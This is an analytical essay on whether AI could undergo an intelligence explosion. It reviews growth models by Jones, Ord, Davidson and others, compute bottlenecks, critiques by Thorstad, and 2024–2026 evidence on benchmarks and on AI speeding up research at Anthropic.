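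Kremer's rule for the growth of world population is the case where *r* is 2.

### Where r comes from

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces recent estimates of *r* to a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Because β is above zero, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so with a fixed number of researchers, every doubling of *A* takes longer than the last.

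An AI company could escape this slowdown because its product can do research. Let *A* now stand for how efficiently AI software uses computers, and suppose that AI systems do all the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines. The number of researchers is then *CA*, where *C* is the available computing power, and putting this in place of *L* gives

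d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If computing power stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with *r* = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, *r* is 1.2, which the table shows leads to infinity in under eight years. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, *r* is 0.7, which leads to a slowdown. Nobody can measure either exponent precisely enough to be sure which pair is closer to the truth.

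This model describes a growing workforce of equally able researchers. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself cleverer. He thinks researchers have yet to model an explosion in intelligence itself, partly because they don't agree on how to measure intelligence.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

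Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects *A* to become infinite in reality. Researchers use such equations because they may describe the path of *A* well until some limit takes over. But he argues that even before that limit, *A* is less likely to head for an asymptote than the standard equation implies.

Part of his argument concerns the form of the equation. Suppose research has slight economies of scale, so that each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. Then d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*, and the doublings take roughly 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time still grows without limit. Ten doublings take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. *A* grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to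 the standard one because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations behaves like this if progress is continuous. More importantly, he argues that AI research advances in steps. He compares it to the feedback howl between a microphone and its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. For AI, each step lasts one generation, which may be months or years.

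In the continuous equation with *r* at 2 and *k* at 1 per year, *A* starts at 1 and becomes infinite after one year. If the same gain of *A*<sup>2</sup> instead arrives in steps, once a year with each new generation, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five years. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but *A* remains finite after any finite number of steps.

If AI improves in discrete steps, its growth can have an asymptote only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord proves that this is enough as long as the gains add up without limit, even if each gain is smaller than the last. A falling doubling time is not enough. If AI improves by a larger multiple every year, its doubling time falls towards zero, but there is no asymptote because each generation still takes a year.

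A process without an asymptote can be more dangerous than one with an asymptote, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* of a time unit and multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. In the second, it takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> of a time unit and adds 1/*n* to *A*. Only the second has an asymptote, with *A* approaching infinity after about a hundred time units. But if *A* starts at 1 in both, then after about two time units it has passed 10<sup>600</sup> in the first and reached only about 3 in the second.

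### Solomonoff's doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple intelligence explosion in 1985. Computer speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

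This is the case where *r* is 2. In Jones's model, that would require λ to be 1 and β to be 0, meaning that AI researchers never repeat each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. In practice, chipmakers have needed ever more researchers and money to keep improving chips at the same pace, and each new generation takes time to manufacture however quickly it is designed.

Suppose, then, that no doubling can take less than three months.

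| Years from the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 4.75 | | 256 |
| 5.75 | | 4,096 |

After 3.75 years, growth becomes steadily exponential. Speed doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold increase, so each year brings as much progress as eight years at the original rate. The minimum doubling time prevents an asymptote, but progress is still fast.

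The two columns are also identical until year 3.75, so someone measuring speeds in the third year could not have told which was under way. Ord thinks this is a general problem. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would not lead to a singularity if the pattern continued, though it might look like the approach to one. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

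### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and a better way to train a model takes months. An AI could redesign its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools, in seconds, but he expects such improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

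If each generation improves on the last by a constant proportion, an explosion would go through several phases. At first people do the research, and *A* grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, the generations get shorter and growth speeds up. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. Eventually *A* nears a ceiling and levels off.

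Even the best reasoner has to do experiments and can't predict every chaotic process. AI might stop improving long before it reasons that well, because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. Ord also points out that AI could become enormously efficient and still be bad at some kinds of work. Much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and more computing power may not help where no such check exists. An explosion in efficiency might then end without producing superhuman AI.

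How sudden the change would feel to people depends mainly on the period when AI takes over the research. If AI did its share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast once AI did half the work, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent. Going from 98 to 99 percent would double the speed, just as going from zero to 50 percent would. So even if automation advanced by the same number of percentage points every year, most of the acceleration would come at the very end.

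Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should revise their longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. By this arithmetic, research would be at most twice as fast as before when AI reached that threshold, and nearly all the acceleration would be still to come. But the warning would give little time if AI could soon do the remaining tasks too, and it would be useless if AI companies didn't disclose how much of their research AI had automated.

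If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress. Ord notes that this would create many of the same dangers as continual acceleration.

### Estimates of how long it would take

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson tried to estimate how long the whole process would take. His model ranks AI systems by the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better software. He assumed that AI able to do every job would need between 10 times and a billion times as much of this adjusted computing power as AI able to do a fifth of jobs, weighted by their economic value. He thought the most likely figure was around 10,000 times. He expected the amount to grow about tenfold a year at first, which would cover a gap of 10,000 in four years. But AI would be speeding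 up the research by then, so the model's central estimate is about three years. Davidson thought AI would take another one to twelve months to go from matching human professionals at all cognitive work to far surpassing people.

Some of his assumptions are already out of date. He guessed that investors would start putting large sums into AI around 2034, but they started much sooner. This affects the date of the takeoff more than its length, which depends on the size of the gap and on how productive AI researchers are.

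A rough calculation shows how quickly AI software might first double in efficiency after AI research is fully automated. If 20,000 people double its efficiency in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson's framework allows for this to become a hundred times harder by the time AI can do the whole job, which raises the figure to 4 million researcher-years. A company that had just trained such a system might be able to run 100 million copies of it as researchers. Dividing the work among them gives a doubling in about two weeks, while the cautious published figure is about a month.

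Dividing like this assumes that λ is 1. The original 20,000 people would need 200 years for the harder doubling, and 100 million copies are 5,000 times as many researchers. If duplicated effort lowered λ to 0.5, which is plausible, the copies would be only about 70 times as fast as the original researchers, and the doubling would take nearly three years instead of weeks.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating. They looked at how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. In Jones's model this number is λ divided by β, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. They concluded that it could well be above 1 and that a software intelligence explosion is plausible.

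The data behind this are weak, however. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* acknowledges that earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models give a substantial probability of a figure above 1, but argues that the models behind those estimates are misspecified and have too little data. AI companies have hired more researchers and bought more computers at the same time, so their records don't show how much of the progress came from each. Giving similar teams very different amounts of computing power would be a more direct test.

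Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much progress an explosion would compress into a short time. They assumed that full automation of AI research would immediately make progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a 60 percent chance of further acceleration after that. They also assumed that software could become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient before reaching its limits, and that returns to research would fall as it got closer. They ran the model many times, each time drawing random values from these ranges.

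| Progress at the normal rate | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

If AI made ten years of progress in one year, it would be nine years ahead of its old trend, just below the ten-year minimum that AI Impacts set for a jump. By Bostrom's definition, though, the takeoff would be moderate or fast.

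Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the specific numbers. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the results look better supported than they are. Running a model thousands of times shows what its assumptions imply, but it can't make up for poor inputs. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential takeoff models as thoroughly as climate and economic models are tested.

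The *AI Futures Model*, by Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo, treats writing code and choosing research directions as separate skills. It extrapolates the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete to predict when AI could do all of a company's coding. Then it estimates how quickly AI would improve at "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress can keep accelerating without more computers. If it doesn't, the model predicts a much slower takeoff. Separating the two skills helps show where the uncertainty lies, but doesn't remove much of it, because taste is hard to measure.

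### A jump from hardware that already exists

AI could also jump without any feedback loop. A *hardware overhang* exists when far more computing power is available than a new AI system needs. Once somebody works out how to build the system, its owners can immediately run it on an enormous scale, without waiting for more chips.

Davidson's 100 million copies are an example. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that can train one can then run a vast number of copies. In his illustration, a tenth of the training machines would be enough to run all 100 million. The number of AI systems able to do the whole job would go from zero to 100 million on the day training finished.

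But the company would probably have been running a slightly worse system on the same machines the day before. If that system could do most of the job, useful work would increase much less than the change from zero suggests. A large jump requires the new system to be much more useful than earlier ones, either because it crosses some threshold or because it uses a different method. Byrnes's undiscovered brain-like algorithm would be a different method, since he expects it to need so little computing power.

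An overhang could also build up during a pause. If developers stopped training larger models for four years while chips became twice as cost-effective every two years, the same budget would buy four times as much computing power. Developers could make that fourfold increase in a single step when they resumed. The jump would depend on how the pause ended, and governments could reduce it by limiting the stock of chips or requiring developers to scale up slowly.

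This kind of jump happens once, because after the copies fill the available machines, further growth has to come from better software or more hardware. AI companies already use advanced chips about as fast as they can get them, which limits the idle hardware a new system could exploit. A more efficient algorithm could still suddenly create an overhang, because it would let every existing chip do more.

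### Would AI researchers run out of computers?

AI systems that do research need computers to run experiments as well as to think. If a company has a million of these systems but can run only a hundred large experiments at a time, most of them may have little to do. This limit matters a great deal for Eth and Davidson's argument, which is about an explosion based on software alone, with the amount of hardware hardly changing.

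Economists use a number, often written ρ, to measure how well one input can replace another. When ρ is negative, extra labour can't make up for a shortage of computers beyond a certain point. If research depends equally on the two, unlimited labour with a fixed stock of computers raises the speed of research by a factor of at most 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. Davidson used a ρ of −0.5 for bottlenecks in his model, which would make the limit here fourfold. A commenter on the debate proposed −1.22 to −0.15 as a starting range for software. Unlimited AI labour would less than double the speed of research if ρ were −1.22, and would make it about a hundred times as fast if ρ were −0.15.

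*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, fitted two models to figures on research staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first, labour could readily replace computing power, so a shortage of computing power would not stop an explosion. The second allowed for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which means that the same number of chips can run fewer full-scale experiments. In this model, labour and computing power were complements, so a shortage of computing power would soon hold research back.

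Their opposite results depend largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. AI developers test many ideas on small models first, but some improvements only help at large scale, and others stop working there. The study has data from just four companies, which is too little to establish how often either happens.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If AI researchers keep finding such improvements, each experiment will need less computing power, so the same machines will be able to run more of them. That would help most with experiments of a fixed size. If researchers always want to test the largest model their computers can handle, they may use the freed computing power to run larger models rather than more experiments. Tamay Besiroglu, whose work on research productivity Eth and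 Davidson draw on, has pointed out that software progress has kept pace with the growth in hardware. This would be expected if software progress depended on having more computers, but it could also be because companies hired more researchers over the same years.

Experiments also take time. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that made discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. More intelligent agents chose better hypotheses, but their tests took just as long. An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 902 time units to finish when each test took as long as a slow physical experiment, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times as fast.

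In the same simulations, an agent that picked the best hypothesis nine times as often as another was never more than nine times as fast. That limit follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, so the simulations aren't independent evidence for it. The limit could also be very high if human researchers rarely choose well. The difference between fast and slow tests is more informative for AI. Luuk accepts that this bottleneck affects purely digital work much less, and a program can test a change to its code in seconds. A new drug, chip factory or power station would still take longer. AI might therefore become far better at AI research well before it made comparable progress in medicine or manufacturing.

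### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the evidence for an intelligence explosion is too weak for such an extraordinary claim. In a summary of Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Harris lists several reasons to expect diminishing returns. By one leading estimate, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody would claim that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

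The figures for chips, however, are less discouraging than they seem. If chip density doubled about every two years, it doubled some 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold fall in productivity over that time means each doubling took about 14 percent more research effort than the one before. If every doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, they could supply that extra effort many times over. Chipmaking has other limits, such as the cost of factories and the size of atoms, and AI software may be different. But a large fall in productivity over forty years is compatible with λ being larger than β.

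The linear gains depend on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains, so a player who gains a fixed number of rating points each year multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor each year. The same history is linear in ratings and exponential in odds. Arguments on the other side have the same weakness, since an exponential curve on one scale may be a straight line on another, equally reasonable scale. Ord's test for an asymptote often avoids this problem, because when a measure goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

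Thorstad also examines the arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers assumed that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportional rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability helped to produce the computer, while an average person would have produced hardly anything important. Thorstad objects that one case can't show that the relationship always holds, and that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but didn't design the first computer. Bostrom argued that the capacity of computers had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so more effort would make it grow faster, but the effort had been rising enormously throughout that time.

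These are good objections to both arguments, but an explosion doesn't require the relationship to hold indefinitely. If it held for ten or fifteen doublings above human level and then failed, growth would stop far short of infinity, but AI could already be far ahead of people. One commenter on Harris's summary thinks intelligence must be able to go far beyond ours, because humans are probably close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves. That is a plausible reason to expect a high limit, but it is little help in predicting how fast AI would approach it.

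Other commenters replied that standard economic models predict runaway growth even when ideas become much harder to find, provided that AI can do most useful work and its output can pay for more AI. A defender of the paper answered that diminishing returns were meant to be one of several reasons for doubt, not a decisive one, and that believers had to provide an argument strong enough to overcome those doubts. Economic models provide part of that argument, but their main assumption is that AI can replace people in nearly all tasks, including the ones that now hold research back.

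The version of the claim that Thorstad disputes is also a strong one, in which AI becomes many times more intelligent than the most intelligent person within months or at most years. A commenter proposed a milder version, that the economy will grow more than tenfold within a decade. That would take growth of about 26 percent a year, nearly nine times the present rate, but it would not require an asymptote or a machine beyond human understanding. Someone could accept all of Thorstad's objections to the strong claim and still think the milder one likely, and so expect a change much faster than the Industrial Revolution.

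## Has AI progress so far been smooth?

Broad measures of AI ability have risen fairly steadily in recent years, apart from a change of pace in 2024. But the same systems' scores on some individual tests have gone from almost zero to almost perfect in little more than a year. Whether progress looks smooth therefore depends partly on what people measure, as it did for steamships.

### Two broad measures

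No single test can track AI progress for long, because early systems fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often become too easy within two years of their release. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines results from 37 tests into one scale with arbitrary units, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

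The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers were also relying more on reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for solving practice problems. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, which is still roughly in line with the newer trend.

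The change in 2024 wasn't a jump by AI Impacts' definition, because the index only began to climb more steeply. People who also count sudden increases in the rate of progress might call it one.

The other broad measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a programmer one second to research problems that take experts a working day. METR judged each task's difficulty by how long people took to do it, then estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time.

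GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. GPT-5, released 29 months later, had one of 214 minutes. That is almost six doublings, or one every five months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from Anthropic, the AI Futures Project and the UK's AI Security Institute are all close to four months. Over one year, the time horizon would grow 3.6-fold if it doubled every 196 days, 8-fold if it doubled every four months and 17-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

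METR can no longer tell whether the trend has continued, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours and it considers any estimate beyond that unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026.

### Scores that leapt

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. Scores in mathematics also rose steeply. Tier 4 of FrontierMath was Epoch AI's hardest set of problems when it launched in July 2025, and the best score on it rose from about 5 percent to 97.6 percent in 14 months.

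Neither comparison is perfect. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The early Tier 4 score is for the original 50 problems and the later one is for 43 corrected ones, so a few of the early answers marked wrong may have been correct.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, so that is the fair score to compare with earlier ones. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

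GPT-6 Astra made much smaller gains on some other tests. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, up from 65.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The time per task improved more, falling from about 75 minutes to 40.

In July 2026, AI was still weak in at least one important area, which was getting better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of this ability based on a complex board game, and the models struggled. A leap on this test would arguably matter more than the one in mathematics, because it could bring AI closer to accumulating knowledge as human cultures do.

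### Why a score can leap when ability rises steadily

Researchers had a similar dispute about earlier language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, that small models couldn't do and larger ones suddenly could. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

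Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the leaps came largely from the scoring. Most of the tests gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. A model that gets each digit right 60 percent of the time will get a whole five-digit number right only about 8 percent of the time, but at 90 percent per digit, that rises to 59 percent. When the researchers gave partial credit, the sudden gains in arithmetic became steady ones. They also produced apparent leaps in image-recognition models by scoring them more harshly.

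Their argument explains the shape of the curve, but the leap still matters, because someone who needs a sum has little use for an answer with four of its five digits correct.

The same effect occurs with long tasks. Suppose an AI system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, and this chance halves at every step.

| Fatal mistakes per 100 hours of work | Success on a one-hour task | Time horizon at 50% success | Success on a 40-hour task |
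|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 81.9% | 3.5 hours | 0.03% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 6.9 hours | 1.8% |
| 5 | 95.1% | 14 hours | 13.5% |
| 2.5 | 97.5% | 28 hours | 36.8% |
| 1.25 | 98.8% | 55 hours | 60.7% |
| 0.625 | 99.4% | 111 hours | 77.9% |

The same steady improvement can look different depending on how it is measured. Progress seems to be slowing down on one-hour tasks, while the time horizon doubles at every step. On 40-hour tasks, success rises from about 2 percent to 61 percent in three steps.

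Ord warns that a time horizon can also mislead in the other direction. It resembles the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure a machine's reliability. If the chance of a mistake fell to zero, the time horizon would become infinite, but the success rate would only have reached 100 percent. The system would be perfectly reliable on the kind of task METR uses, mostly routine professional work on a computer, but it might still be worse than people at creative work or at learning from a few examples. Ord also thinks such a rise in the time horizon is unlikely to make generations of AI much shorter, because the time horizon measures how long a system can keep going, not how fast it works.

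The assumption behind the table allows a rough check on whether harsh scoring explains the recent leaps. For success on a fixed task to rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent, the rate of fatal mistakes has to fall about elevenfold, or three and a half halvings. At the time horizon's pace of one halving every four months, this would take about 14 months, but on ARC-AGI-3 it took less than six. The FrontierMath scores imply about seven halvings in 14 months, twice the time horizon's pace.

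This calculation is crude, because real tests mix easy and hard problems, and ARC-AGI-3 also counts how many moves a player needs. Still, it suggests that AI really did improve faster on these two tests than on METR's tasks. Developers probably work hardest on skills that famous tests measure. There are also dozens of tests, and people talk most about the ones with the steepest curves.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

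Past trends would be a poor guide if AI had begun to speed up its own development. Most of the evidence on this comes from AI companies. Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. These figures don't show how much faster the research went, since Claude could lead a project that people would have finished just as quickly.

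In a public report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a figure above two plausible.

On 5 November METR published a more independent estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

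The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets only 1.4. METR says the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

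METR also acknowledges that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports another caveat from METR, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The acceleration is hard to see from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's public index was still close to its old trend in September. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's result depends partly on models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at released models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading doesn't fit the data once the unreleased models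 are included. People who rely on public scores may therefore get several months' less warning than the companies do.

### Is AI the cause?

METR is confident that Anthropic's speedup was not caused by faster growth in the computing power it uses for training. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered substantially in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR saw only some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

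Outsiders can't check the estimate of 80 percent, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

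Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into them, and a company doesn't speed up twelvefold just because each employee feels twelve times as productive. In May 2026, METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

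Ajeya Cotra thinks the polls may be roughly right. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works backwards from the doubling in overall progress.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power didn't grow any faster than before, software must have improved two to three times as fast.
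2. Software research needs both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase in labour now needed to sustain the pace may be about tenfold.

The second step is sensitive to how much weight labour has relative to computing power. In the kind of model Cotra uses, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times as much labour if the two matter equally. It takes less than 4 times as much if labour has 70 percent of the weight, and about 21 times as much if labour has 30 percent. The agreement between her figure and the polls is therefore weaker support than it looks.

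Programmers' output is no easier to interpret. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from the amount of code they produce, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. If coding is half of people's work and the other half takes as long as before, even instant coding could only double what they finish. When the amount of code grows much more than that, they have probably changed how they work, perhaps by testing many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

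### Has a self-sustaining loop begun?

A feedback loop can speed up research without sustaining the acceleration by itself. Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published the same month, he argued that the public record showed no such explosion and that results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat.

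METR's later findings weaken Naam's case because they draw on models he couldn't have seen. They don't refute Cunningham and colleagues, because AI could double the speed of research and the speed could then stay at that level. METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in this, since its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

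In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

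Revenue is another possible sign of acceleration, and companies can't raise it by tuning a model to a test. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased.

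A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Every year, a company that starts with 9 units of revenue triples it, while another that starts with 1 unit grows tenfold. Their combined revenue rises 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

### What the sceptics and forecasters expect

Mohamed El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) argued against an intelligence explosion on the grounds that no AI system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, that progress had no inflection point, and that research was bringing diminishing returns.

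The first claim still largely holds, since people direct the work at Anthropic and AI mostly assists them. The second was already doubtful when he made it, because Epoch AI's index had turned upwards in 2024. The line on his graph would have stayed straight whatever the test results were, because he calculated it from the growth of computing power and a formula that converts computing power into performance.

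As evidence of diminishing returns, he cites MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Annual gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research rose almost fivefold. But gains must shrink as scores approach 100 percent. A model that improves from 88 to 91.6 percent makes 30 percent fewer errors. Steady improvement looks like a slowdown here for the same reason as in the column for one-hour tasks above.

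Forecasts have moved less smoothly than AI itself. Sarma and colleagues compare surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, and the one for full automation of labour moved 48 years closer. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the attention it attracted may have changed opinions as much as its abilities did.

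The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The experts thought it 80 percent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. If it came by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) in 2047. The institute's definition is demanding, because AI would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Even so, the institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

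Others expect the main changes much sooner. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on the pace of AI. Some of its tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that last months. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about unreleased models, though their employers benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

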